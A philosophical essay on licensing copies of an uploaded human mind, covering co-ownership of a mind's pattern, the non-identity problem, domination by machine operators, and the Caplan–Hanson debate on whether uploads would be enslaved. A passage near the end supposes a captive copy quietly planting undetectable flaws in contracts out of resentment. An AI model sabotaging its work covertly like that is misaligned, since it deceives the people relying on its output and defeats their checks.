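Bostrom and Shulman observe that some AIs could have goals that don't refer to the AI itself, and that copies of such an AI would all want the same things. These copies would have no reason to undercut one another. But the lawyer's copies each want a decent income for themselves, as she does.

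Time also makes the copies less interchangeable. They all start as the lawyer was when she signed, but a copy who spends five years on shipping disputes has a pattern that nobody else has. She can promise exclusivity in that later pattern, although a client who doesn't need a shipping expert can still get the older version elsewhere. Hanson expects uploads to copy whole teams at once, which could have a similar effect. A client who wants ten particular people who are used to working together needs all ten to agree, and their other copies are a poor substitute.

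### What co-owners of a copyright may do

The law already covers information owned by several people, but the rules differ from country to country. In the United States, each co-owner of a copyright may use the work and license others to use it without asking the rest, but must share the licensing profits with them. All co-owners must agree to an exclusive licence. Co-owners of an American patent may also act alone, and each may keep the money she makes unless they have agreed otherwise. In Britain, every co-owner must consent even to a non-exclusive copyright licence.

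The patent rule would leave the copies undercutting each other. The American copyright rule does better because the copy who accepts $10,000 has to divide it among 1,001 people, so she keeps $9.99 and loses $500 a year in wages. Her share of the fee equals her share of the group's loss, so she gains from a licence only when the group as a whole gains. But a buyer could get round the rule by paying her with something hard to divide, such as a good job.

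The British rule would let the lawyers offer real exclusivity, since none of them could grant a licence alone. It would also give each of the 1,001 a veto. One copy could refuse to consent unless she got half the fee, and a copy paused in storage could not be asked. If the rule covered all copying, any of them could stop any other from making a backup. That could lead to their deaths, whereas a stubborn co-owner of a novel just loses the others money, so the rule would have to exempt copies that a mind makes of herself in order to survive or travel. American and European law already make a similar exception for people who back up a program they have bought.

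None of these rules gives every copy an owner's full rights, and no rule could. Steiner holds that a set of rights is coherent only if people can fulfil all the duties it imposes without conflict. Suppose copy 12 permits a company to copy the pattern and copy 417 forbids it. The company may go ahead if copy 12 has an owner's full power to permit copying, but it may not if copy 417 has an owner's full claim against unauthorised copying. This conflict doesn't arise with most property, because my hammer and your car are separate things, but the 1,001 lawyers all have the same pattern.

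At most one person, then, can fully own a pattern. The lawyer fully owned hers until the first copy woke. By agreeing to the copying, she agreed, knowingly or not, to become a co-owner, as the copies have been from the start. Someone who believes in full self-ownership must either accept that a person can fully own herself while owning only a share of her pattern, or say that a mind with copies isn't a full self-owner. The first option seems better, because a copy can fully control her own body and working hours without limiting anyone else's control of theirs, and only the power to create more people like her has to be divided.

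### Families that decide together

Hanson describes families of copies that decide centrally how many copies to make. Copies who share ownership could form such a family and act as a single seller. They would have a strong reason to join, because Hanson expects competition among uploads to keep most wages near subsistence, and a family that controlled its own numbers might do better.

Such a family would be more fragile than an ordinary cartel. A cartel can tolerate a small oil producer that stays out, because it can pump only from its own wells, but a single copy who stays out can supply the entire market. She also has a reason to stay out, because the more the others restrain themselves, the more her licence is worth. The family therefore needs all 1,001 members to take part, or a law that binds everyone to its decisions.

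A law of that kind would disadvantage outsiders. Bostrom and Shulman warn that easier coordination could help companies form cartels at the public's expense, and clients who wanted cheap contract lawyers might make the same complaint about the family. But many countries that forbid companies to fix prices let workers bargain together over wages, and the family's members are mostly protecting their wages.

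Family control would also have drawbacks for the members. If the family decides by majority vote, 501 lawyers can authorise new copies against the wishes of the other 500. Those who lose the vote can't leave and take the power to license with them, because that would end the family's control. A copy who joined freely in exchange for a share of the fees agreed to this restriction, but one who woke up as a member had it imposed on her, even though the people imposing it remember the same childhood.

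### Restricting sales to protect investment

Bostrom and Shulman suggest another possible reason for limiting sales. If individual AI instances could freely sell the valuable intellectual property they embody, people might have too little incentive to invest in training and improving AIs and in making the results widely available.

A company might spend $50 million training an AI lawyer and plan to recover the money by licensing 50,000 copies at $1,000 each. If the first copy owns herself and may license her pattern, she can offer it to the same clients for $10. The company would then lose most of its $50 million. Seeing this, some other companies would stop training AI lawyers. Others would run only a few copies, on closely guarded machines, so that no copy could sell her pattern. The public would then get little benefit, and the copies would have no freedom.

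Human employers face a milder version of this risk. They train people who may leave for a rival, and many governments limit the contracts that would prevent it. The risk is greater with a copy because it could take its training to any number of employers at once, rather than to one at a time as a human does.

The argument has less force in the contract lawyer's case. She paid for her own education, and the developer bought permission to make 1,000 copies, without exclusivity. Unless it overpaid, the developer can earn back its $1,000 per copy even if other companies have copies too. The lawyer's own investment is most at risk, and perhaps that of future students, who may not spend years at law school if the first copy of each graduate can give the result away. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the copies are also at risk, because they may depend for their living on the intellectual property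 they all embody, and one copy that sold it cheaply could ruin the others.

The argument shows only that somebody has to pay for training. Governments could fund it, clients could pay in advance, or copies could agree to pay their trainers out of their earnings. Restricting sales might be the cheapest method, and Bostrom and Shulman claim only that some restriction might be needed.

A copy who freely agrees to such a restriction after waking is exercising her self-ownership, so the restriction doesn't conflict with it. Steiner's theory leaves little room for a restriction she never accepted. He derives people's enforceable duties to one another from property rights, contracts and the redress of wrongs, and a company's hope of recovering its costs is none of these. The company would have to show that it still owned something in her pattern, which returns us to the claim that makers own the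 people they make.

Woollard is more accommodating. She thinks that what you own is mostly yours to use as you see fit, but that there can be good reasons to withhold some of an owner's usual rights. She borrows an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a homeowner in a historic district may not paint her house without permission but still owns it. A copy who may not license her pattern can still choose her work, move to another machine, make backups and refuse to let anyone copy her. The nature of what she owns also provides a good reason for the restriction, since any sale she made would take value from 1,000 people with the same title.

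But a company that wanted to protect its investment might also ask for a ban on working for its rivals, since a copy uses the intellectual property the company paid for every time she drafts a contract. The company would then mostly control her body and her time, and by Woollard's test she would no longer own herself. A copy can therefore own herself under a ban on selling the pattern to others, but not under a ban on using it to live and work.

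The rule would also have to apply to the original. She and the copies hold the same title to the same information, so a rule that bound only the copies would give her a privilege that nothing about the pattern justifies. But if the rule binds her too, she can license her pattern freely only once. After that she needs the agreement of whoever the rule protects, and if that is the developer, her $1 million sale was closer to an assignment than to a licence.

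## Can a copy be wronged by a licence it owes its existence to?

Even if a copy owns herself and never agreed to anything, the developer has a defence that no human employer could use. The developer started her only because the lawyer granted a licence, so without the licence she would not exist. If she finds her life worth living, the licence has not made her worse off. The developer concludes that she has no grounds for complaint, whatever the terms.

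We can test this defence by comparing two licences. Under the free licence, the copies may leave as soon as they wake, but they start with no money and owe for their hardware, and their wages barely cover the debt and a plain way of life. Under the command licence, the copies can't leave, and the developer chooses their work, their hours and whom they may talk to. The developer treats them decently, with plenty of rest and pleasant virtual surroundings, so they live more comfortably than the free copies. Both kinds of copy find their lives worth living.

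### Kavka's slave child

Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a very similar bargain. A rich man offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. They sign, and the contract leaves them no way, legal or illegal, to free the child later. The boy's life is hard but worth living. Jean Kazez's *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells the story with a couple who want the money for a yacht, a fairly enlightened master, and a boy who doesn't wish he had never been born.

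If the couple had refused, any child they had instead would have been conceived at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm, and would have been somebody else. So their refusal would not have given this boy a better life. Kavka still called what they did outrageous. Selling a child and keeping a slave are both wrong, but Kazez stresses that the puzzle is about the act of creating him.

The command licence closely resembles this contract. The lawyer is in the couple's position and the developer is in the rich man's, though the developer pays $1,000 a copy instead of $50,000. In both cases, the creators are paid for creating people who will be held captive.

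But the boy has never known any other life. A copy has much more to miss, because she wakes as an adult who remembers a job, a spouse and plans for the weekend. She may also be the same person who took the money, whereas the boy clearly is not.

### The non-identity problem, step by step

The developer's defence is a case of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Applied to the licence, it goes like this:

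1. An act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody.
2. An act is bad for somebody only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
3. Without the licence, the copy would never have existed.
4. Her life is worth living, so existing is no worse for her than never existing.
5. So the licence is not bad for her.
6. It is not bad for anyone else either.
7. So granting it was not wrong.

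The same reasoning applies to whole populations. *Persons in Prospect* describes a case in which people in the twenty-second century walk to work and read by candlelight because we wasted the resources they needed. If we had been careful, different couples would have conceived different children, so the people short of resources can't say we should have saved some for them.

Step 3 is much weaker for copies than for children. A couple who wait a month will have a different child, whereas a stored file stays the same until the developer runs it. The developer can then keep the copy captive or leave her free, and on most views of identity she will be the same person either way. A captive copy can therefore say that the developer could have made her and left her free.

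The developer might answer that it would not have bothered to make her otherwise. But that concerns what the developer wanted, not what she needed in order to exist. A father could equally say that he would never have had a son if he had not been allowed to beat him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* finds a similar answer in the philosopher David Heyd, some of whose language suggests that creators cannot wrong a child as long as they were free not to create it, even if they could have given that same child a better life. Few people would accept that the father cannot wrong his son.

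The defence also covers only the act of starting the copy. Once she exists, she would be better off if the developer let her go. In Kavka's case, the couple cannot free the boy, but his master could at any time. Under the command licence, one company both creates the copy and holds her captive, and its reasons for creating her don't excuse holding her.

The problem is harder for the lawyer. If the developer will buy only a command licence, the lawyer is in the same position as Kavka's couple. She has to choose between captive copies and no copies, and she can't free the copies afterwards.

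The question is also harder if the developer edits the file before running it, for instance to give the copy a strong wish to please, because that copy might not have existed without the edit. If the edit is slight, she is presumably the same person who would have existed without it, and she can say that the developer made her worse off. If the edit is drastic, she is more plausibly a new person who owes her existence to it. So the more thoroughly the developer rewrites a person, the stronger its defence that she would not otherwise have existed, which is a reason to doubt that the defence is sound.

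If each copy is the lawyer herself, the developer can't use the defence, because she existed before she signed. Each captive has lost the freedom she remembers having the night before, so the developer also can't claim that the lawyer has gained a thousand extra lives, all worth living, and lost nothing.

### If we accept the conclusion

Some philosophers think we should accept step 7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Boonin holds that it is not wrong in these cases to create someone whose life is no worse than no life at all. He thinks our intuitions mislead us because a low quality of life is normally a sign that somebody has made a person worse off, and we carry that expectation over to the rare cases where nobody has. The encyclopedia's objection is that people who fully understand the distinction still think the acts are wrong.

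Heyd goes further and applies his view even to lives not worth living. In his terms, creating such a person is neither right nor wrong but "genethical", a separate category. He still allows that creating someone can wrong other people. If a man leaves broken glass in a wood just before conceiving a child, and the glass affects when he conceives, his own child can't complain of being cut, but a neighbour's child can. Similarly, lawyers already in practice could complain if a thousand new ones drove down their pay. Such complaints cast doubt on step 6, but they count against creating free copies as much as captive ones.

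Boonin's view gives a sensible result for the free licence. The copies are poor, but nobody is holding them captive, and it is hard to see whom the lawyer has wronged by letting them exist. His view excuses much less than the developer needs for the command licence, because it does not excuse keeping the copies captive. At most it excuses the lawyer for signing, and even that is doubtful if she knows that the copies will be captives.

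Many philosophers instead reject step 1 and judge an act by how much wellbeing it produces, whoever enjoys it. If the choice is between a thousand free copies and a thousand captives, they can favour whichever group would be happier, which in my two licences might even be the captives. If the choice is between a thousand captives and nobody, they have to favour the captives, provided nobody else loses too much. They may also have to prefer a vast number of copies whose lives are barely worth living to a much smaller number with excellent lives. Parfit called a result of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion, and a developer with enough computers could create such a vast population very quickly.

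### Too little, or too high a price

Kavka had two objections to the couple. The first is that the boy's life is restricted, meaning it lacks some of the main things that make human lives good. *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall, 2011) quotes a passage in which Kavka gives high priority to providing everyone with the means to live "at least a minimally decent life" and take part in the major activities of a community. Creating someone who will live below that level can be wrong even if she prefers her life to not existing.

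Whether the free copies meet the minimum depends on how poor they are. A copy who has some evenings off and a few friends probably does, while one who works every waking hour to keep her machine running does not. The comfortable captives are a harder case. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock describes a decent minimum as a reasonable promise of things like pleasure, learning and relationships with others. A captive could have all three, with other copies as her friends. To condemn the command licence, we have to count directing one's own life among the things a decent life needs. Most people would, but then the objection is to the captivity itself, and raising the captives' standard of living would not answer it.

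A minimum also seems to condemn too many people. Kazez asks whether it would have been wrong for enslaved Americans to have children, knowing that the children would be slaves. She first requires that no solution imply it was wrong, but begins to question this requirement in the discussion that follows.

Kavka's second objection avoids this difficulty. He thought the couple were using their control over who comes to exist to extort unfair terms from their child, like someone who finds water in a drought and charges whatever thirsty people will pay. By contrast, an enslaved couple who have a child demand nothing from it in return for its existence. Rendall develops the point with the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's example of a doctor who overcharges for an operation that saves a patient's life. The patient gains more than the doctor and would agree to the price, but the doctor has still exploited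 him.

This also explains how it can be wrong to create someone on bad terms when it would have been fine not to create her. Wertheimer points out that nobody has to marry, but people who do should share the housework fairly, and a wife who does all of it can complain even if she would rather be married than single. Similarly, the lawyer and the developer have no duty to make copies, but once they do, they owe the copies a fair share of the benefits.

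A copy can be poor without having been overcharged. Rendall describes a couple who can give their daughter the necessities but will need her to work from the age of fourteen to support the family. He finds nothing wrong with their having her, unless they spend her wages on luxuries. By that standard, the free licence is acceptable if the copies are poor because computers are expensive, but not if they are poor because the developer takes whatever they have left. Even a tenth of a $100,000 salary comes to $400,000 over forty years, which is a lot to charge a copy when the developer paid only a $1,000 licence fee and the cost of starting a file. The command licence takes the copy's freedom, and it is hard to think of any cost to the developer that would justify that.

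Wertheimer suggests the competitive market price as a rough guide to what is fair. Rendall imagines children choosing among all possible parents, and expects that they would easily find some who did not want to sell them. Copies would do worse in such a market, because companies want cheap labour and most parents don't. If competition pushes uploads' wages towards subsistence, as Hanson expects, the market price of existence could be nearly everything a copy earns. Rendall also reports Ruth Sample's warning, especially relevant here, that a bargain can be unfair even if everybody offers it.

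Parfit objected that Kavka's concern about using people does not explain what is wrong with burying nuclear waste, since we don't use the people it will harm. This seriously limits the concern as a general solution to the non-identity problem, but it doesn't matter much for licences, because the developer wants the copies for the work they will do.

Whether a copy is wronged may not depend only on its creators' attitude. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, David Wasserman argues that parents wrong a child if they have it mainly to supply tissue for a sibling, even if its life goes well. But Kazez imagines a couple who have a child simply because they want one, while visiting a state where every child born becomes a slave at eighteen. They don't mean to use anybody, yet having the child there still seems wrong. Likewise, a developer with kind intentions could wrong its copies by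 giving them no way to leave, while one that cares only about profit might treat them fairly because the licence requires it.

### Whether being glad to exist waives a right

In a 1986 reply, James Woodward rejects step 2. He describes an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, but it also violated his right not to suffer discrimination, so people can wrong someone without leaving him worse off. If everyone has a right not to be made a slave, the command licence violates that right, however much the copies prefer their lives to not existing.

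Parfit answered that people can waive their rights. A surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life does not violate her rights, because she would have agreed. A copy who is glad to exist would presumably have agreed to being created too.

Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, think this gets the role of consent wrong. Consent matters when an act would wrong somebody without it, so we first have to know what we owe that person. They call the reasons that come from such claims "second-personal", because one person can address them to another, as when someone tells you to get off her foot. Reasons to make someone's life, or the world, go better are of a different kind. If a surgeon gives a sleeping woman a nose job without asking, he wrongs her even if she likes the result, because making her better off didn't entitle him to operate.

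A copy, too, can be glad to be alive and still hold that the developer had no right to make her a captive. Hurley and Weinberg point out that Parfit himself similarly allows that a teenage mother's child can be glad she had him and also agree that it would have been better if she had waited. They add that agreement to a damaged life doesn't count for much when the alternative is no life, because such a choice is too much like a threat.

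Another, simpler answer to the developer is that it can ask a copy what she wants as soon as she wakes. We guess what an unconscious patient would want because we can't ask her. If the copy wants to leave, the developer has no use for a theory about what she would have agreed to before she existed.

Rendall argues that people should not be able to waive some rights. Suppose there are 10 apartments and 1,000 applicants. If applicants may waive their right to a habitable home, landlords can choose those who will accept the worst conditions. The successful applicants will be glad they could waive the right, since otherwise somebody else would have got the apartment, but tenants as a group will live in worse homes. Allowing copies to waive their freedom in return for existing would similarly worsen conditions for copies as a group.

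A rule against squalid apartments can leave a real applicant on the street. If a rule against captive copies prevents a copy from being made, no copy exists to suffer from the lack of a life. This difference seems to me to help Rendall's case.

It is less obvious what these rights imply for the free licence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Velleman's view that a child has a right to be born into "good enough circumstances", because life is a predicament that parents must equip their children to face. A copy of the lawyer is better equipped than any baby, since she can already practise law, but a baby usually has someone to feed it. Hurley and Weinberg don't set a standard of care for creators, but they say it should depend partly on the creators' motives and on how easily they could have done better. A company with idle computers could easily run each copy free of charge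 while she looked for work, so it may wrong her by charging her from the first minute. An upload who could barely afford to make one copy would not wrong that copy if she shared what she had.

The lawyer has rights too, but they don't conflict with her copies' rights, because owning her pattern lets her permit copying but not control the copies. The encyclopedia describes a possible conflict between parents and children. Parents may claim a right to use their own gametes and labour as they like, and if nobody can respect both that right and their children's rights, the theory is inconsistent.

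Another way to reject step 2 is to say that an act can harm people without leaving them worse off overall. In an example from Seana Shiffrin, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, so you are richer but also hurt. Elizabeth Harman thinks that causing someone pain, distress or disability harms her, even if she could not have existed without it. On this account even the free licence harms the copies, because each wakes to find that her spouse is living with somebody else. The usual objection is that a surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save his life would count as harming him too. That is true, but surgeons do need a good reason to cut people open, and they give them painkillers. The lawyer and the developer would also need a good reason to cause the copies this distress, and should do what they can to reduce it.

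### Would the copy approve of having been made?

Both licences pass Hanson's test, because the copy would consider her own life worth living. Kazez doubts that a small surplus of good over bad is enough. She imagines skipping her medicine and alternating between being wildly fun and wildly nasty to her children. They might have slightly more good moments than bad ones, but that would hardly justify skipping it. A commenter replies that if a life is worth living, the good in it outweighs the bad. The commenter is right about the total, but that does not show that somebody may cause the bad part when she could have avoided it.

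Bostrom and Shulman propose a more demanding test. They think AIs that can evaluate their own creation should be designed and treated so that they are likely to approve of it. A copy can prefer life to death without approving of having been created. A captive lawyer who loved her freedom, for example, might want to go on living and still say that nobody should have made her on these terms. The free copy is more likely to approve, especially if she can see a way out of debt.

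The lawyer can predict whether her copy will be content with its life better than a parent can for a child. The philosopher Peter Herissone-Kelly, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that prospective parents imagine a possible child's life from the inside and ask whether they would be content with it. Parents have to guess at their child's tastes and ambitions, but the lawyer knows the copy's because they are her own. If she would hate to wake up under the command licence, the copy will hate it too. She loses this advantage if the developer is allowed to edit the file.

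Editing also lets the developer pass the test easily, by making a copy who approves of the terms instead of improving them. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to design an AI with particular motivations, but they add that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. That advice matters for unedited minds too, since people can be grateful for lives that are mostly painful.

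It does not rule out a copy who is cheerful, approves of her creation and still cannot leave. If the edit made her a new person, she can't say that the developer could have made her with different wishes, but it could have made her with the same wishes and let her leave. If she is as content as the developer claims, it would lose nothing by giving her that freedom. If it insists on withholding it, it must expect that she may one day want to leave, and her approval today does not entitle it to stop her then.

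## How much power would licensees gain over copies?

A copy who owns herself, owes the developer nothing and has every right to leave may still be unable to go, because whoever operates the machine she runs on can stop her. A thief with a stolen file has the same power, as does a company that rents computers to free copies, so the power doesn't come from the licence. But the lawyer's licence would give one company that power over up to 1,000 people.

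### What the operator of a machine can do

Suppose the developer has promised each copy that she may leave after thirty days' notice, and one of them gives notice. If the contract counts only the days she experiences, the developer could pause her indefinitely on the twenty-ninth day without her noticing, and the notice period would never end.

The developer could instead delete her and start again from a file it saved on the morning before she resigned. The copy who wakes doesn't know about the resignation, and the developer can try to persuade her to stay. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, and the developer makes fifty attempts from the same file with slightly different pitches, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. The copy who agrees remembers only one conversation. Hanson similarly wrote in 1994 that people might combine drugs or even torture with the ability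 to rerun an experiment from an identical starting point. He did not recommend it, and he suspected that ordinary human values vary enough to make it unnecessary, but he thought somebody would probably do it if it worked.

All of the copy's messages pass through the developer's machine, so the developer can block them or answer them itself. If the copy asks to speak to the original, the developer could have another copy pose as the original. The developer could also run more copies than the licence allows, and threaten to hurt one copy unless another obeys.

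Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could imprison, mistreat or murder a digital mind invisibly, inside a computer. Hanson adds that torturing an upload need not leave any physical evidence. By contrast, someone who kidnaps a human needs a building and food, and neighbours might notice. If the developer restores a copy from a file saved before the abuse, the copy won't remember it and so can't report it as an escaped human could.

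The developer has less power over a copy who deals with the outside world. If she talks to clients, she can tell one of them that she wants to leave, and a client who has known her for years may notice if she has forgotten the previous week. A developer that wanted to hide its treatment of her would give her work she could do without talking to anyone, such as drafting documents.

### A developer that never uses its power

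Many companies would do none of this. They might let their copies choose their own cases and live in pleasant virtual houses, and never pause them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaiah Berlin made famous the view that liberty is the absence of interference. On that view, such a company's copies are free.

The philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he goes back to the ancient Romans, who thought a slave lacked freedom because he depended on his master's will, however much latitude the master gave him. A free person could choose as she wished, with the law's protection, whatever other people wanted her to do. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's three-part definition from 1996, under which one person dominates another to the extent that she has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the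 other is in a position to make.

A copy has practical reasons to care about a power that the developer isn't using. Someone else may come to hold it if the developer's managers retire, or if the developer goes bankrupt and a creditor who has never met her takes the machines. Even while the power goes unused, she will hesitate to ask for a raise or tell a client about the developer's mistake if the people who read her messages can switch her off. The developer then gets its way without interfering, so someone who counted only its interferences would wrongly conclude that she was free.

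On this view, being able to harm someone amounts to domination only if you could do it with impunity, so domination is less common than it might seem. Almost anyone could stab a neighbour, and a nurse could turn off a patient's ventilator, but neither could expect to get away with it, because neighbours, relatives and coroners ask questions. The developer's impunity comes mostly from privacy. If nobody outside can see what happens on its machines, a law against deleting copies may do little to reduce its power over the copies.

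Domination also comes in degrees, and Pettit holds that any amount of it takes away some freedom. A copy under the free licence might have a second computer waiting and a friend who expects her call every evening, in which case the developer would dominate her only slightly. Under the command licence, the developer controls nearly everything about her life.

Pettit's definition of domination doesn't depend on consent. If a copy wakes, reads the contract and freely decides to stay on a machine where the developer can delete her, the developer still dominates her. She may have good reasons to accept that, as sailors had when they put themselves under a captain's command, but her agreement doesn't reduce the developer's power. The original also dominates any copies she runs on her own computer, because she can switch them off, even though she shares their memories and probably wishes them well.

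### Before the lawyer signs

So far the seller has been a free woman with a job and a machine that the developer doesn't control. If she already runs on the developer's machine, the developer has the same power over her while they negotiate. Ordinarily it would have to offer enough to make signing better for her than refusing. But if it might switch her off for refusing, it could offer nothing and still get her signature. It wouldn't have to threaten her, because she knows she is running on its machine.

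The developer could also test its offers on a copy before it had a licence, by starting one without permission and deleting her once it knew the lowest price she would take. The original would have no way of finding out. If the original hired an adviser, the developer would carry their messages and could read them.

If the developer trained the AI that is selling the licence, it has also influenced what she wants. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI who resembles a normal human in every essential respect. Her makers monitor her constantly during training, usually without her knowledge. The training might eventually shape her so that she would agree to the monitoring if she learned of it. The paper argues that her consent would still be morally objectionable if it rested on earlier deception and brainwashing. A developer could train an AI to agree to licences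 in much the same way before asking her for one.

A desire isn't suspect just because a developer gave it to a mind, since parents and teachers shape people's desires too. But Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that creating AIs as willing servants would impair their autonomy, and that this is a reason not to create them, though other reasons might outweigh it.

Somebody independent could tell some of these cases apart by offering the mind an obviously terrible licence, such as one that lets the developer torture her copies for fun. A mind whose training gave her a love of contract law can still refuse it, but one whose training made her agree to any licence will accept. If she accepts, her agreement to the real licence is no evidence that its terms are acceptable. A refusal is reassuring but not conclusive, since a developer that expected the test could train her to pass it.

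### One mind in 10,000

Even if no developer pressures anyone, the choice of whom to copy can have much the same effect as pressure. Suppose a developer asks 10,000 minds for a licence with no safeguards. The copies would have no right to leave, no limit on their hours and nobody outside to call. Only one mind accepts, and the developer makes a million copies of her. About 99% of the population, now 1,010,000, is then either the mind who asked for least or a copy of her.

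The copying raises the share of the population that would accept a licence without safeguards from 0.01% to about 99%, at least if the copies still think as the original did when she signed. Nobody has changed their mind, but a survey would find overwhelming support for such licences. If the copies could vote, they could abolish the safeguards that everyone else relied on. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production.

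The 99% figure depends on the number of copies. With only 1,000, the mind and her copies would be about 9% of the population, and with 10,000 they would be half. The figure also assumes that nobody else is willing to license. If each of the other 9,999 sold 1,000 copies on good terms, there would be about ten million people with safeguards, and the million without safeguards would be about 9% of the total.

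So the result depends on whether developers prefer the mind who asks for no safeguards. They have reason to, because safeguards cost money. If it costs $500 a copy to keep a computer ready for any copy who wants to leave, safeguards for a million copies cost $500 million. A developer willing to pay this might lose its customers to a rival that isn't.

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expected investors to profit most from "voluntary slaves", workers who would willingly accept subsistence wages. He thought investors could produce them by copying compliant people. With some editing, the workers might even choose to give any surplus income back to their owners. He doubted that it would matter much whether such workers were slaves or free. A free worker on subsistence wages spends everything on necessities, and a slave's owner pays for the same necessities, so the worker has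 nothing left over in either case.

A free lawyer on subsistence wages and a captive one on the next machine may have the same standard of living, but only the free lawyer has the power to refuse to draft a contract that cheats pensioners and look for another job. On Pettit's view, this power is most of the difference between freedom and slavery.

Readers of the chapter disagreed about how far such selection would go. In *Superintelligence 18*, one commenter called the idea of selecting people who would donate everything to an employer fanciful, since people on low wages have little to donate. The commenter thought it mattered more whether people would make copies who earned little, and that if many would, employers would not have to search hard. Another, who had pointed to the egoists willing to be copied with "absolutely minimal" assurances, expected that once wages had fallen, people facing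 starvation would let others modify their minds or experiment on them in return for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain.

A third person thought that emulated brains would keep the evolved instincts that stop people from working for nothing. Someone answered that the employer might be the worker's own family of copies, so loyalty to it would resemble loyalty to relatives, and employers would select strongly for it. This is plausible for a family business, but a captive copy has less reason to feel loyal to a company that bought her pattern from someone else.

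The one mind in 10,000 who agrees to sign may not be compliant. She might be an egoist, or she might have been behind on her hardware bills that week, though the fee would not pay her copies' bills. A developer who selects for willingness to sign will therefore find careless or desperate people as well as docile ones. Bostrom and Shulman's warning about an exploited underclass concerns the docile. To find them, the developer would have to select again, perhaps by running one copy of each of a hundred willing sellers and keeping the one who complained least. It could then have a workforce that never objects, without having edited any files.

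### Caplan and Hanson on whether uploads would be slaves

The economist Bryan Caplan and his colleague Robin Hanson argued about whether employers would use this kind of power. Reviewing Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Caplan (2016) asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find and drive them with threats of hunger, pain and death. A month later he argued from five premises that "a large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves". He regards this as a good outcome for humans and not as a crime because he doubts that uploads would be conscious, but if they were, the outcome he predicts would be an atrocity.

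Caplan first argues that most people wouldn't see uploads as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. In another post, Caplan (2016) predicted that people would treat uploads worse than other mammals, and more like characters in a videogame. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either be volunteers who think of uploads as human and expect decent treatment, or be killed against their will. But volunteers may not get the treatment they expect, and Hanson concedes that he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery will stay the same.

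Caplan's next premise is that humans' early control over the copies would make slavery an option. Hanson doesn't dispute this. In *The Future of Slavery*, he even accepts that where slavery is legal, one productive captive would be enough to fill a whole slave sector with copies, which strengthens Caplan's point. He thinks the number of slaves would depend on how useful employers found them.

On that, the two men disagree most. Caplan holds that, morality and law aside, a selfish employer has only one reason not to enslave workers, which is that it doesn't know how much they can do. He thinks this is especially clear when employers can choose docile workers in advance. Hanson answers that control over a person's pain, actions and income are separate rights, which people have combined in four main ways:

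- Full control. The owner decides nearly everything and threatens pain, as with galley rowers or cotton pickers.
- Mixed control. The worker decides many details and keeps some income, and the owner seldom uses pain, as with many domestic slaves.
- Debt. The worker chooses her own job and home but owes a fixed sum, a share of her income or both.
- Ransom. The owner sells the rights back to the worker or to people close to her.

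Full control suits simple work that an owner can easily watch. In complex work, the worker knows things the owner doesn't and can do a lot of damage if she is angry. Hanson therefore expects most employers to do better with mixed control or debt, and writes that "Debt should be good enough." He doubts that slavery would raise productivity much, since it hurts motivation. He also doubts that employers would prize docility. In the psychological research he consulted, passive people tend to be more neurotic and somewhat more agreeable, and of the two, only agreeableness generally makes people more productive.

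Caplan thinks copying would let employers find out how much their workers can do. An employer could run a few dozen copies, tell them that their lives depended on the result, and then demand the same performance from all the others. Caplan explains that earlier slaveholders couldn't do this because an owner who threatened to execute every slave whose output was below the ninetieth percentile would have to kill nine out of ten. With copies of one person, an employer could set a quota that all of them could meet.

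In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour and do not drive the world's most productive people. Caplan answers that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. He says that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not free to quit, worked quickly and successfully in fear of execution. He admits that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was generally unproductive, but says this was because the camps mainly aimed to crush hated enemies.

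The bomb is an unusual example of complex work because anyone could see whether it exploded. A flaw in a contract can go unnoticed for ten years, until a dispute exposes it. Testing a few dozen copies would show the developer how fast the lawyer can draft, but not whether a captive with a grudge had planted such a flaw. Comparing drafts of the same contract from ten copies might not reveal it either, because the copies would share the grudge and might well plant the same flaw. Hanson therefore has the better argument about contract lawyers, while Caplan's is stronger for work that a machine can check at once, such as fixing a program so that it passes its tests.

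A commenter on Hanson's post calculated that if an upload produces only 0.1% more than it costs to run her, and supervising her also costs 0.1%, her owner makes nothing. The commenter added that an employer could control uploads more cheaply by punishing one harshly and then copying her. Every copy would remember the punishment, so the employer would only need to pretend that it would punish them again. With a million copies, the original punishment would cost almost nothing per copy.

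Caplan's last premise is that human control would persist. As the number of uploads grew, treating them well would cost more, and employers who had bred them for docility would have little reason to fear a revolt. Hanson thinks several trends count against this premise, including stronger states, better credit markets and more complex jobs that are easier to sabotage. He admits that watching people and stopping them from escaping is also getting easier.

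As historical support, he writes that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and made up about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some of Hanson's historical statements are wrong and others debatable. The figure for the South is certainly too low, since the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among about twelve million people in the slave states, or roughly a third.

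History would be a poor guide here even with the right figures. By Hanson's own account, most slaves were captured in war, and owners seldom raised slave children because it took too long to pay off. Both facts limited the supply of slaves, but a developer with one file and enough computers can make more copies without capturing or raising anyone.

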